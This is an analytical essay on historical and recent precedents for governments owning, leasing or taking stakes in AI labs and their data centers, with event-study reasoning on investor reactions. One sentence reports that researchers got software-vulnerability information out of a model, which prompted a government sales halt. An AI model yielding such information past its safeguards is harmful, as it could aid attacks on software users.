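In 1966, a Conservative member of Parliament said that the prospect of nationalization had cut steel investment drastically. The Minister of Power answered that investment had risen from £55 million in 1964 to between £60 million and £70 million (Hansard, 1966). A wider measure was almost flat, at £86.2 million in 1965 and £83.6 million in 1966 (Hansard, 1970). Neither measure settles whether the threat of nationalization reduced investment, because owners were already worried about it in all of these years. Labour had nationalized steel in 1951, and the threat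 of another takeover persisted after the Conservatives sold most of the industry back.

### The closest case for each form

The Chilean government's purchases before 1971 are the nearest match for a minority stake. Chile bought a quarter of one new Anaconda mine and 51% of Kennecott's El Teniente, in deals that included commitments to expand. Kennecott lent El Teniente the $80 million that Chile paid for its share, and the Export-Import Bank lent another $110 million. The deals brought in money and expansion, but within four years a new government took full ownership of the mines. Lenders who see OpenAI's proposed 5% stake as a first step toward control have a precedent, although 5% is much less than 51% and American courts protect owners better.

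EDF is the best match for a takeover that keeps selling the lab's products, because it served a growing market and combined competing networks. British Steel resembles what could happen if a state bought a lab just before demand fell. No case matches a takeover that ends product sales. Mexico's oil industry after the boycott comes nearest, but it lost only its foreign customers.

Venezuela's 1976 oil nationalization most closely resembles a takeover of AI labs that includes their data centers. The government took wells, pipelines and refineries from companies that had already stopped planning for the long run, and it later had to invite some of them back for their money and skills. The American railroads are comparable to labs that the government directs but does not own, except that the government guaranteed the railroad owners' income, while a lab ordered not to release new models would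 receive no payment under that order.

### Why growth makes AI different

These industries grew slowly enough for a state company to pay for much of its own expansion. EDF's early goal was to double electricity demand every ten years, which means growth of about 7% a year. The hyperscalers' capex, by contrast, has been growing about 70% a year.

Suppose a company needs *v* dollars of equipment and buildings for each dollar of yearly sales, loses a fraction *δ* of their value each year, and wants to grow at a rate *x*. To keep the same proportions it must invest this share of its sales every year:

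*v* × (*x* + *δ*).

An electricity company with *v* = 3, growth of 7% and depreciation of 4% would need to invest an amount equal to 33% of its sales. If it funded half of that from its own revenue and borrowed the rest, as EDF did, investment would take about 17% of sales. A data center business with *v* = 1, growth of 70% and depreciation of 15% would need to invest 85% of sales. Funding half of that from revenue would take about 43% of sales, before wages, power or any payment to the treasury. The values of *v* are only illustrative, and *v* = 1 is generous to the data center business. At 50% growth, it would still need to invest 65% of sales.

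A state-owned lab would therefore have to borrow or ask the legislature for much more than EDF did, and it could not raise its prices as easily, since its customers could switch to a private or foreign model. Budget delays would also do more harm, because a state company whose investment plan arrives a year late ends up about 7% short at EDF's rate of growth and 41% short at the hyperscalers' rate.

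## The Defense Plant Corporation and privately run state factories in World War II

In most of those cases, the government ran the industry it had taken over, usually through a state company. During the Second World War, the United States paid for and owned thousands of new factories, but private companies ran them. Under a similar plan for AI, the government would own data centers, and the labs would rent and operate them.

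### Why companies would not build

In May 1940, as Germany overran France, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 planes a year. American companies had made about 30,000 between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Executives feared that new plants would stand idle once the emergency passed, because the War Department had abruptly cancelled its orders with machine-tool makers after World War I and industry had just spent a decade with more capacity than it could use. Eugene Grace of Bethlehem Steel refused to spend his stockholders' money on plants that would have "no commercial value".

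That summer, federal officials offered the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright a loan for the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati, at 3% interest, and another $22 million interest-free for working capital. The company would repay the plant loan only through an $800 charge on each engine the military bought, and it would own the plant at the end. It still refused. The law capped its profit at 8% of the contract price, and the $800 would have made its profit look larger. That reason seems to me more important than the usual explanation, which is that orders could have stopped before the charge had paid off the plant. Curtiss-Wright had not pledged its own credit, so an idle plant would have cost it little.

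### How the leases worked

Clifford Durr thought the offer absurdly generous. He was a lawyer at the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lender that Congress had created in 1932 to fight the Depression. He argued that the government should own whatever it paid for and lease it to companies that knew how to run it. Congress gave the RFC the necessary powers in June 1940, and in August the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC). A typical project went like this:

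1. The War Department, the Navy or another agency asked the DPC for a plant and proposed a company to run it.
2. The DPC approved the request, often within a day, and paid with money that the RFC drew from the Treasury.
3. The company built the plant, ordered the machinery and passed the bills to the DPC.
4. The DPC kept title to everything and leased it to the company.
5. The company ran the plant and sold the output to the military under a separate supply contract.
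6. After the war the company could usually buy the plant at a price set by a formula. If it declined, the government looked for another buyer.

Henderson (1946), in *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*, reports that in about 70% of cases the agency that wanted the plant repaid a fixed part of the cost at once and promised the rest if Congress later voted the money. This let an agency get up to 2.5 times as much plant out of its budget, but Congress still had to decide whether to fund the rest, and at the end of 1945 the agencies still owed about $2 billion.

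*Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White 1949) describes the first DPC lease, which the carmaker Packard signed in September 1940. The DPC agreed to spend $8 million on machinery for making Rolls-Royce aircraft engines. Britain, which would get two of every three engines, was to pay $16 million. Packard owed the DPC $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the US government. It could add that rent to the engine's price, but no other charge for the machinery, so the rent came out of the military's budget. At the planned 800 engines a month, rent on the American third would have been $400,000 a month, enough to repay the DPC's $8 million in 20 months.

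Packard could buy the machinery for the higher of two prices. One was its cost plus 4% interest a year, minus 10% depreciation a year. The other was its cost plus the same interest, minus the rent already paid. At full output the second price would have dropped to zero in under two years, but the first would still have been about 70% of cost after five years, without compounding. Many contractors in the First World War had gotten machinery almost free after the military had paid for it, and the rule stopped Packard from doing the same.

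Many later leases charged a nominal rent, often $1 a year, because the military would have paid back any rent through the price of the goods it bought. Other tenants paid full rent. The DPC also came to charge some tenants rent equal to depreciation, so that they had no advantage over competitors who used their own plants.

The DPC handled a shortage of machine tools differently, ordering tools before anyone knew which factories would need them. It paid toolmakers 30% in advance and canceled each order when a manufacturer bought the tool. Guaranteeing demand this way can cost very little when buyers appear. Henderson puts the RFC's commitments under the program at about $1.9 billion and the net cost of the tools it had to take at less than $3 million.

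### How much it built

By the end of 1945 the DPC had authorized $8.97 billion of projects, about 65% of it for machinery and 33% for buildings. American Affairs counts more than 2,300 facilities. More than a third of the money went to aircraft and engine plants, and most of the rest went to aluminum, magnesium, steel and synthetic rubber.

White puts total wartime spending on industrial facilities at about $25 billion and says the government directly financed two-thirds of it. The RFC and its subsidiaries provided about half of the government's share, so the DPC paid for roughly a third of the total. American Affairs credits the DPC alone with two-thirds, but it seems to confuse the DPC's share with the whole government's. The public share was even higher in aviation. The official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II* says the government paid almost 90% of the cost of expanding and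 converting aircraft production.

Most of this money came in one burst. The RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $2.1 billion of plant projects in the 18 months before 1942 and $2.6 billion in the first quarter of 1942 alone. By the last quarter of that year, the pace of authorizations had fallen by 85%. The DPC is therefore good evidence that a state can pay for a sudden expansion, but it provides little evidence about whether a state would keep raising its spending every year for a decade.

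### Tax write-offs and reimbursement contracts

Bankers disliked government ownership, and officials sympathetic to them designed two ways for private money to pay instead.

| Method | Who held title | Who lost if demand ended | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPC lease | Government | Government | $9.0 billion authorized |
| Five-year tax write-off | Company | Company, less the tax it saved | About $6.5 billion of facilities |
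| Reimbursement contract | Company at first, then government | Government, once it had certified the plant | $342 million |

The write-off let a company deduct the cost of a defense plant from its taxable profit over five years, instead of at the normal rates of 5% a year for buildings and 10% for equipment. At an illustrative tax rate of 40%, a $100 building would save its owner $40 in tax over five years, instead of $10 at the normal rate. But the owner still had to earn back the other $60, and would struggle to do so if orders stopped early. Companies used the write-off mostly for small projects, and the certificates the War Department issued averaged less than $300,000.

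Under the reimbursement contract, called the Emergency Plant Facilities contract, a company borrowed from a bank to build a plant, and the government repaid the cost in 60 monthly payments to the bank. Payments could start only after the company had finished building and obtained a government certificate, so neither the company nor the bank could be sure of the money beforehand. The government also had to hold enough cash to repay the whole loan, so it paid the bank interest on money it already had. Curtiss-Wright tried this contract and came back to the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) in 1941.

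All three methods resemble proposals for AI. A tax write-off would help a hyperscaler with large profits but not a lab that is losing money. A reimbursement contract is close to a take-or-pay contract with the Treasury as customer. The wartime version failed because of its conditions rather than its basic idea.

### Aluminum, from one producer to three

Planes needed aluminum, and Alcoa had made all the raw aluminum produced in the country since 1888. Federal planners relied on Alcoa for market information, and the company assured them that it had plenty of capacity. They later calculated that Roosevelt's aircraft program would leave them at least 600 million pounds short. *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (Field, 2018) puts the industry's capacity in 1939 at 325 million pounds a year.

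Officials wanted half of the new aluminum capacity to go to companies other than Alcoa. In June 1941 DPC staff had nearly finished a deal with Reynolds Metals, which made foil and other products from Alcoa's metal. Jesse Jones, who controlled the RFC, then took over and negotiated for a week with Alcoa's chairman. Under his deal the DPC would own the new plants. Alcoa would build all 600 million pounds of capacity and run 500 million, and Reynolds would run the rest. Alcoa would keep 15% of its plants' net profit and pay the other 85% as rent, and the DPC would cover any loss. Alcoa could set the price of the ore it sold to the government's plants. If demand fell below 75% of Alcoa's capacity, the government's plants would have to cut output twice as much as Alcoa's own plants.

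A Senate committee condemned the terms, and the dispute caused months of delay. Less than 10% of the new capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, and aluminum shortages disrupted aircraft production through much of 1942. Capacity then grew quickly and reached 2.3 billion pounds a year in 1943.

Alcoa ran most of the new aluminum plants, but unlike other tenants it had no option to buy them. In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that Alcoa held an illegal monopoly. The government sold or leased most of its aluminum plants to Reynolds and to the industrialist Henry Kaiser, who was new to the business, and by 1950 Alcoa had only about half of the country's capacity. If the government had supported construction with loans or tax write-offs instead, Alcoa would have kept the plants. Because the state held title, it could choose who would compete in the industry after the war. An AI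 lab that agreed to run state data centers without an option to buy them would run the same risk of the government transferring them to its competitors.

### What the plants did for postwar growth

Congress set rules for selling surplus war property in 1944, but sales were slow. White's figures imply that by September 1947 the government had sold about $2.1 billion of roughly $5.1 billion of industrial property, most of it from the DPC. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) reports that buyers paid about 40% of construction cost in a sample of 18 large plants sold by early 1947. Field thinks these prices were mostly fair. Many plants attracted only one bidder, and the military had scattered them around the country to protect them from bombing. Manufacturers scrapped most of the specialized tools because nobody needed thousands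 of bombers anymore.

Economists disagree about whether the wartime effort made the country more productive. Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that manufacturers learned better methods during the war and kept using them. He estimates that total factor productivity (output growth that extra labor and capital do not explain) rose about 3.4% a year in the 1940s, almost twice as fast as in the 1930s. Field replies that part of this gain was ordinary recovery, because Gordon measures from 1940, when unemployment was still close to 15%. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) finds that manufacturing productivity fell 1.40% a year from 1941 to 1948.

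State-owned factories account for much of that fall. Field's 2018 paper has manufacturing output growing 1.98% a year and labor 1.94%. He gives labor a weight of 0.7 and capital 0.3, so productivity growth is

1.98 − (0.7 × 1.94) − (0.3 × 6.75) = −1.40% a year.

Capital grew 6.75% a year including government-owned plants, but 3.90% a year without them. Counting only private capital, productivity fell 0.55% a year. Field values the government's plants at cost, less retirements, which may overstate both their value and the decline in productivity. If they were worth 40% of that value, as the early sales suggest, productivity fell by 0.7% to 0.9% a year, depending on whether the same discount applies to the plants of 1941. Even this smaller decline doesn't support the idea of a wartime productivity miracle in manufacturing.

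Field blames the damage on the sudden change in what factories made, which would have hurt private plants as well, so his result does not show that state ownership caused it. Factories did learn, but mostly about particular planes and ships that the country soon stopped making. Gordon remains unconvinced. Data centers should hold their value better than bomber plants, since the same chips can serve many models, though they could still lose most of it if demand for AI collapsed.

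The wartime record on private investment is mixed. Private manufacturing capital grew 3.90% a year between 1941 and 1948, up from 1.11% between 1929 and 1941, so public factories did not stop manufacturers from investing. However, the earlier period includes the Depression, which makes it a low baseline. Investment outside manufacturing suffered because materials went to the war effort. Housing starts, for example, fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944.

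Garin and Rothbaum compared 90 counties outside the main industrial areas, where the government had built large new plants, with about 1,400 similar counties. Family earnings in the plant counties rose 5% to 10% more over the next 40 years, and men born there in the 18 years before the war earned 2.5% more a year as adults. The comparison is reliable only if the government chose sites for reasons unrelated to local prospects. The historian Mark Wilson, whom they quote, supports this in part. He found that military and civilian officials, rather than members of Congress, chose the sites, mainly by looking at transport, power, water and labor. Garin and Rothbaum do not claim that the whole country gained, since jobs in one county could have come at another's expense. They also warn that highly automated plants may not bring the same benefits. That may apply to data centers, which need few workers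 once they are running.

### What state-owned data centers would cost

The DPC filled a gap in private investment that AI does not have at present. The five hyperscalers plan to spend about $800 billion in 2026, while Garin and Rothbaum put the government's entire wartime spending on plants at $255 billion in 2021 dollars. At first, state data centers would mostly replace private ones. They would add much more compute if a takeover had already ended the labs' products or scared off lenders, because developers would then fear idle capacity, as Grace did in 1940.

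The yearly cost to the state depends on the rent it charges the labs. Suppose the state owns $100 billion of data centers, with 70% of the value in chips and 30% in buildings, and borrows the full amount at 4%. At the earlier depreciation rates, it would spend $15.2 billion a year on replacements and $4 billion on interest. The labs would pay for power and staff. The table shows the state's yearly cost after rent.

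| Rent the labs pay | Fleet stays the same size | Fleet grows 70% in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Full cost, $19.2 billion | Nothing | $70 billion |
| Half of the cost | $9.6 billion | $79.6 billion |
| Nominal | $19.2 billion | $89.2 billion |

The $70 billion in the top row is a loan that later rent could repay, while in the bottom row taxpayers pay for everything. Rent also affects how many chips the labs ask for. The DPC's auditors found "excessive disregard of cost", which arose partly because the agencies requesting plants were spending the DPC's money. A lab with free chips would have even less reason to economize.

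The sums would be much larger for OpenAI and Anthropic. Another year of 70% growth would raise their estimated share of the hyperscalers' capex to between $240 billion and $410 billion. The labs could not hand the state all of the roughly $90 billion a year they now spend on compute, because they have promised much of it to cloud companies. The state would have to take over those contracts, wait for them to expire, or limit itself to capacity beyond what the labs had already ordered.

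A state landlord could also drive out private ones. Its full-cost rent of 19.2% of a data center's value is about a quarter less than the 25.2% that a private owner needs, though part of the gap exists because taxpayers would bear some of the risk. Hyperscalers that expected to compete with it would build less for the labs. The DPC tried to address this problem by charging depreciation rents.

### Who would keep the revenue

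Under a DPC-style lease, the labs would keep their customers and revenue, and pay rent out of that revenue. Anthropic's sales comfortably exceed its spending on compute, so it could pay full rent at its present scale. OpenAI, which was losing money early in the year, would need investors to cover part of the rent. Those investors would keep the profits if the lab succeeded, so they would have a reason to go on paying. The state would take the risk that worries lenders most, which is that a data center sits empty.

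Companies ran the government's synthetic rubber plants, which cost about $700 million, on behalf of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) instead of leasing them. Under a similar arrangement for AI, customers would pay the state, and the state would pay each lab a fee. Investors would then have little reason to fund the labs, so the state would have to finance growth itself. The RFC could reuse the money it collected without asking Congress each time, but an AI agency that had to hand its revenue to the Treasury would depend on a yearly vote for its chip budget.

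The labs would probably want to keep ownership of their models under either arrangement, and some evidence on patents supports letting them. Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues find in *The Public Origins of American Innovation* that government-funded patents held by private owners made up about 2% of American patents but explain roughly 20% of medium-term swings in productivity growth. Government-owned patents had little effect on average, though this may be because the government kept the inventions that had few commercial uses. Models also differ from patents, so the findings may not apply to them.

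Even if the state left a lab's revenue alone, investors would worry about the lease. The state, as owner of the building, could refuse to renew the lease, or renew it only if the lab accepted limits on what it released. An option to buy at a price fixed in advance, like Packard's, would reduce that risk for buildings. It would help less with chips, because at 20% depreciation a year they would lose 36% of their value in two years. The government took about that long to sell two-fifths of its surplus plants.

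The state could instead own only the buildings and power supply and let the labs or cloud companies buy the chips. The government already leases out the land for OpenAI's Ohio campus. For every $100 billion of data centers, the state's share would be $30 billion, with a full-cost rent of $2.4 billion a year. Private investors would still have to provide the other $70 billion and replace the chips as they aged. This would cover the assets most exposed to a takeover threat and leave the chips with companies that have customers to pay for them.

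## How investors reacted to US government stakes and interventions in 2025 and 2026

During the Second World War the US government owned factories but did not take shares in the companies that ran them. Since 2025 it has done nearly the opposite, taking shares in companies that keep their own plants. Many of these companies are publicly traded, so their share prices show within hours whether investors expect the government's involvement to help or hurt.

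### How an event study works

An event study separates the effect of one piece of news from everything else that moved a share at the same time.

1. Choose the day investors first learned the news, and a window of a few days around it.
2. Use earlier trading to measure how the share usually moves with the market. A share that tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1% has a beta of 1.2.
3. Multiply the market's return on each day of the window by beta. This gives the return the share would normally have had.
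4. Subtract that from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return.
5. Add up the abnormal returns and compare the total with the share's ordinary noise, meaning how far it strays from the prediction on days without news.

If a share's return typically differs from its expected return by *s* on a single day, its total return over *n* days typically differs by about *s* × √*n*. A longer window catches slow reactions, but an effect has to be larger to stand out. The method also measures only the part of the effect that investors didn't expect. If they already thought a deal was 60% likely, its announcement moves the price by 40% of the full effect.

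### Intel in August 2025

On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares to the government, equal to 9.9% of those already outstanding, for $8.9 billion. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most questions. The money came from federal awards that Intel had won but not yet received.

The table uses the S&P 500 as the market and assumes a beta of 1.2, a round figure for Intel.

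| Date | News | Intel | S&P 500 | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | First reports of talks about a stake | +7.4% | 0.0% | +7.3% |
| August 15 | | +2.9% | −0.3% | +3.3% |
| August 18 | Reports that the state would convert grants into a stake of about 10% | −3.7% | 0.0% | −3.7% |
| August 19 | SoftBank buys $2 billion of new shares | +7.0% | −0.6% | +7.7% |
| August 20 | | −7.0% | −0.2% | −6.7% |
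| August 21 | | −0.2% | −0.4% | +0.3% |
| August 22 | Trump announces the deal | +5.5% | +1.5% | +3.7% |
| August 25 | | −1.0% | −0.4% | −0.5% |

The abnormal returns over the eight days add up to about 11.5%. If Intel's daily return normally differs from the prediction by 3%, the first day's jump is well outside the usual range. The eight-day total is much weaker evidence, because ordinary noise over eight days would be about 8.5%, and a total of at least 11.5% in either direction would occur by chance about one time in six.

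Intel's shares rose 5.5% on August 22, but a speech by the chair of the Federal Reserve lifted nearly all shares that day. Subtracting the market's move leaves a gain of 3.7 percentage points specific to Intel.

The terms of the deal cannot explain why Intel's share price rose. If investors had been certain that Intel would get its grants anyway, issuing 433.3 million shares in return for them would have cut the value of each existing share by about 9%. If investors had given up on the grants entirely, they would have seen Intel selling shares at $20.47 when the market price before the first reports was about $22.20, which would have cost existing shareholders a little under 1%. Investors must have seen something else in the deal, probably that the government would now want Intel to succeed and might steer customers or further money toward it.

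Relief may explain part of the rise in Intel's shares. On August 7 Trump had demanded that the company's chief executive resign, and the shares fell about 3%. A deal that ended the president's hostility was worth something to shareholders even if the state never helped Intel. That kind of gain is weak evidence on whether state ownership is good for a company, because the state created the threat it then removed.

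Intel's share price moved much more on news of a private investment. It rose about 23% in a day after Nvidia announced on September 18 that it would buy $5 billion of Intel shares at $23.28 each and develop chips with the company.

### Mineral companies that doubled and tripled

The biggest gains came at small mining companies.

| Company and date | What the state gave | What it received | Share price on the first news |
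|---|---|---|---|
| MP Materials, July 2025 | $400 million for shares, a $150 million loan, a ten-year price floor and guaranteed purchases | About 15% | Up about 50% |
| Lithium Americas, September 2025 | Easier terms on a $2.26 billion loan | 5% of the company and 5% of its main mine | Nearly doubled |
| Trilogy Metals, October 2025 | $35.6 million, and approval of a road to its Alaskan mining district | 10%, with an option on another 7.5% | More than tripled |

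MP Materials mines rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The Defense Department priced its stake at $30.03 a share, the previous day's market price, so the purchase itself did not subsidize the company. But the department also guaranteed MP at least $110 per kilogram for its main product, nearly twice the Chinese market price, and promised that it or other customers would buy everything a new magnet factory made for ten years. MP's market value rose by about $2.5 billion in one day, roughly six times what the government paid for its stake. Shareholders were clearly responding to the price floor and guaranteed sales, which work much like a take-or-pay contract.

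These gains overstate what a typical company should expect from a state shareholder. The government picked companies whose output it wanted more of, and all of them could have refused. Its stake in Trilogy came with approval for a road, without which the mine would be hard to develop. The investments were also large relative to the companies, whereas MP's $400 million would cover less than four days of Anthropic's compute spending at its third-quarter rate.

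US Steel is the one case in which Washington obtained lasting control rights, but its share price can't be used to estimate their cost. When Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a "golden share" that lets the president veto plant closures and other decisions. US Steel's shares rose about 5% after Trump cleared the purchase. Nippon had already agreed to pay $55 a share in cash, so the price rose only because the sale had become more certain, and Nippon's owners bear any cost of the vetoes.

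### A share of chip sales to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. On the first trading day after the news, Nvidia fell 0.4% and AMD 0.3%, about the same as the S&P 500's 0.3% fall, so the agreement apparently cost investors nothing.

The earlier news about export licenses had a much larger effect. When Nvidia disclosed in April that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip in China, its shares fell 6.9% while the market fell 2.2%. When it said in July that the government would grant the licenses, its shares rose 4.0% while the market slipped 0.4%. By August, investors were weighing the 15% charge against China sales that Nvidia had only just regained.

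The charge was also small. Nvidia had estimated that the license rule cost it about $8 billion of sales in one quarter. Fifteen percent of that is $1.2 billion, compared with total revenue of $46.7 billion for the quarter. Few sales followed, partly because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December Trump offered licenses for the more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of sales.

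A revenue share would cost a lab much more if it covered every sale. Fifteen percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $2.5 billion, raising its operating loss from $0.6 billion to about $3.1 billion.

### Anthropic after the Pentagon label

OpenAI and Anthropic were private during the events that concern them most, so there was no stock price to use in an event study. Their funding rounds and sales can be used instead, but these respond more slowly.

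In February 2026 the Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act and to declare it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported the formal notice on March 5.

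Anthropic told a court that it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. But its annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the end of May, as Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* reported. The court claim may still have been right, since revenue might have grown faster without the label, though a company asking for quick relief has reason to stress the damage. Anthropic was short of compute throughout, so it could sell other customers any capacity that a government contractor gave up. A lab with spare chips could not have offset lost sales this way.

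The courts have not settled whether the label is lawful. A federal judge in California ruled on August 27 that it was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the label, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Investors kept paying more for Anthropic in total, though not always for each dollar of its sales.

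| Date | What had happened by then | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | Nothing public beyond the dispute itself | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Late May | Federal ban and supply-chain label | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 18, share sale | Export order, OpenAI stake talks, Democratic win in Congress | About $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
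| December 4 | Two weeks of trading | About $2.3 trillion | $89 billion, estimated | 26 |

The ratio fell by almost a quarter between February and May. A serious new risk would cause a fall of roughly that size, but so would sales growing faster than even an optimistic forecast, because the February price already included some of the growth. The ratio recovered by December with the political risks still in place, so the earlier fall is weak evidence of a lasting discount. In the last row, the valuation is the November figure scaled by the share price, and the revenue is an analyst's estimate.

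### The June export order

The government order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off sale for 18 days came eleven days after Anthropic confidentially filed its draft prospectus on June 1. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, wrote that investors now had to ask whether a valuation near $1 trillion accounted for the risk that the government could switch off the company's main product overnight.

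David Linthicum, a cloud analyst Roytburg interviewed, expected a quick truce followed by another clash about six weeks later. He also thought that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model, and that foreign customers might gradually move to suppliers in their own countries. According to media reports she cites, the order followed a complaint from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable. Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic and also sells rival models. A lab's competitors can therefore use the state's power to stop sales against it, and shareholders face this risk regardless of who owns the lab.

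The intervention also hurt customers. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for drafting court documents, had Canadian developers who used Fable. It filed a federal complaint arguing that the government had no authority to cut them off (Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*). A company that builds its product on one lab's model now has a reason to keep a second supplier ready.

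Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% in the third quarter, down from almost 150% in the second. The order may have scared off buyers, but the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other causes for the slowdown: customers disliked several of the company's models, Fable had problems with its data-retention rules, OpenAI released a strong model, and summer demand is usually weak. He also reports that Anthropic's price on prediction markets, a rough measure before the listing, fell only about 4% when the third-quarter revenue came out.

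### What buyers of Anthropic's shares accepted

Anthropic's November share sale was the first time the public could put a price on a frontier lab. Its prospectus had an unusually long risk section, taking up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 at SpaceX (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The company warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" because of its views on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). The listed dangers include investigations, selective enforcement, unfavorable treatment in government purchasing and visa decisions that affect staff (Newsbeast, *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*). Nolan adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

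A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that the danger is likely, because companies list whatever a disappointed shareholder might later sue over. Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus differ on nationalization. Nolan's article lists it among the political risks. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, argues that the prospectus may have missed the narrower danger that the government could seize control for far less than the $1.4 trillion Anthropic was then seeking.

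A government could take control of Anthropic by taking only two shares, without buying any of its publicly traded stock. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and a trust holds another that elects four of the seven directors. Courts would struggle to put a market value on these two shares, since nobody buys or sells them. Public shareholders would keep their shares and get no compensation, while the company's new controller could discontinue its products.

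The elections that gave Democrats both chambers of Congress did not deter buyers of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a week after the elections, on November 10. Eight days later it sold the shares at $83 and increased their number from 825 million to about 980 million. It raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The underwriters then bought extra shares, which lifted the total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

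Some of that demand is weak evidence of how investors judged takeover risk. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors, many of whom probably did not assess the legal risk of a takeover. The $26 billion of privately sold shares went to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which all earn money when Anthropic buys compute. They might accept political risk on the shares to protect those sales.

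The valuation was also well below the $2 trillion that people had discussed in early October. Trading since the IPO has been too volatile to show why. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). On November 24 they fell 6.5% to $81.91, while the Nasdaq index fell 1.5% (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*). Four days of trading are too few to estimate a beta, so nobody can calculate a proper abnormal return for that day. It would be −5% with a beta of 1 and −3.5% with a beta of 2.

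Analysts blamed high valuations, insider sales, cheaper rival models and rising interest rates for the drop. Neither account cites a takeover as a reason. The shares jumped 15.9% on November 30. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* linked the rise to a higher revenue estimate and upcoming purchases by index funds. The shares reached $126 on December 4, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*.

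These swings are larger than any plausible discount for political risk. If owners expect to recover 60% of their investment, a 3% yearly chance of takeover lowers the value of profits ten years away by about 11%, and a 10% chance lowers it by about a quarter. With a 10% chance, the loss rises to about a third if owners get 60% of a share price that the threat has already lowered. Anthropic's shares rose 54% in the ten days after November 24 without any news about a takeover, so nobody could detect a discount of any of these sizes in the price.

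### Talk of stakes in the labs

On June 5, Trump confirmed that officials were considering public stakes in AI companies and described the American public becoming "a partner". He said his ideas and Senator Sanders's "aren't that far apart" on economics. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) cites a CNBC report that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman for over a year. The administration had just agreed to give nine quantum-computing companies $2 billion in return for shares, including about 1% of the chip maker GlobalFoundries. Those companies received money for their shares, whereas OpenAI would not under Altman's proposal.

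The share prices of the labs' listed shareholders don't give a clean measure of the reaction. If Anthropic gave away 5% of its shares, Amazon's stake, worth about $190 billion in June, would lose $9.5 billion in value. That is less than half a percent of Amazon's market value, well within an ordinary day's movement. Other news often affects prices at the same time. Trump's November remark about a stake in Nvidia came on the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, which sent the Nasdaq to its best day since April 2025.

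Giving the government a 5% stake could still pay off for shareholders if it made a takeover less likely. Existing owners would lose 5% of their claim at once. Assuming they would recover 60% of their claim's value in a takeover and profits are ten years away, they would break even if the gift lowered the yearly chance of a takeover by about 1.3 percentage points and kept it there. That reduction is modest, which may explain why a lab would volunteer a stake. The gift protects shareholders only if later governments treat it as a settlement, and Chile's government went from partial to full ownership of its copper mines within four years.

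In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* listed Sanders's fund and a possible Democratic Congress as the last of its five themes, behind competition and customers cutting their AI spending. Altman told a reporter in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He has an incentive to say this because he wants to list OpenAI next year, but Anthropic's order book supports his claim.

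### Indifference, subsidy or the wrong kind of event

Nvidia's shareholders did react sharply when the US government closed a market to the company, and again when it reopened one. They ignored the 15% charge because it was tiny and because Nvidia's alternative was selling nothing. Investors in these cases seem to care much more about access to customers than about who else owns shares.

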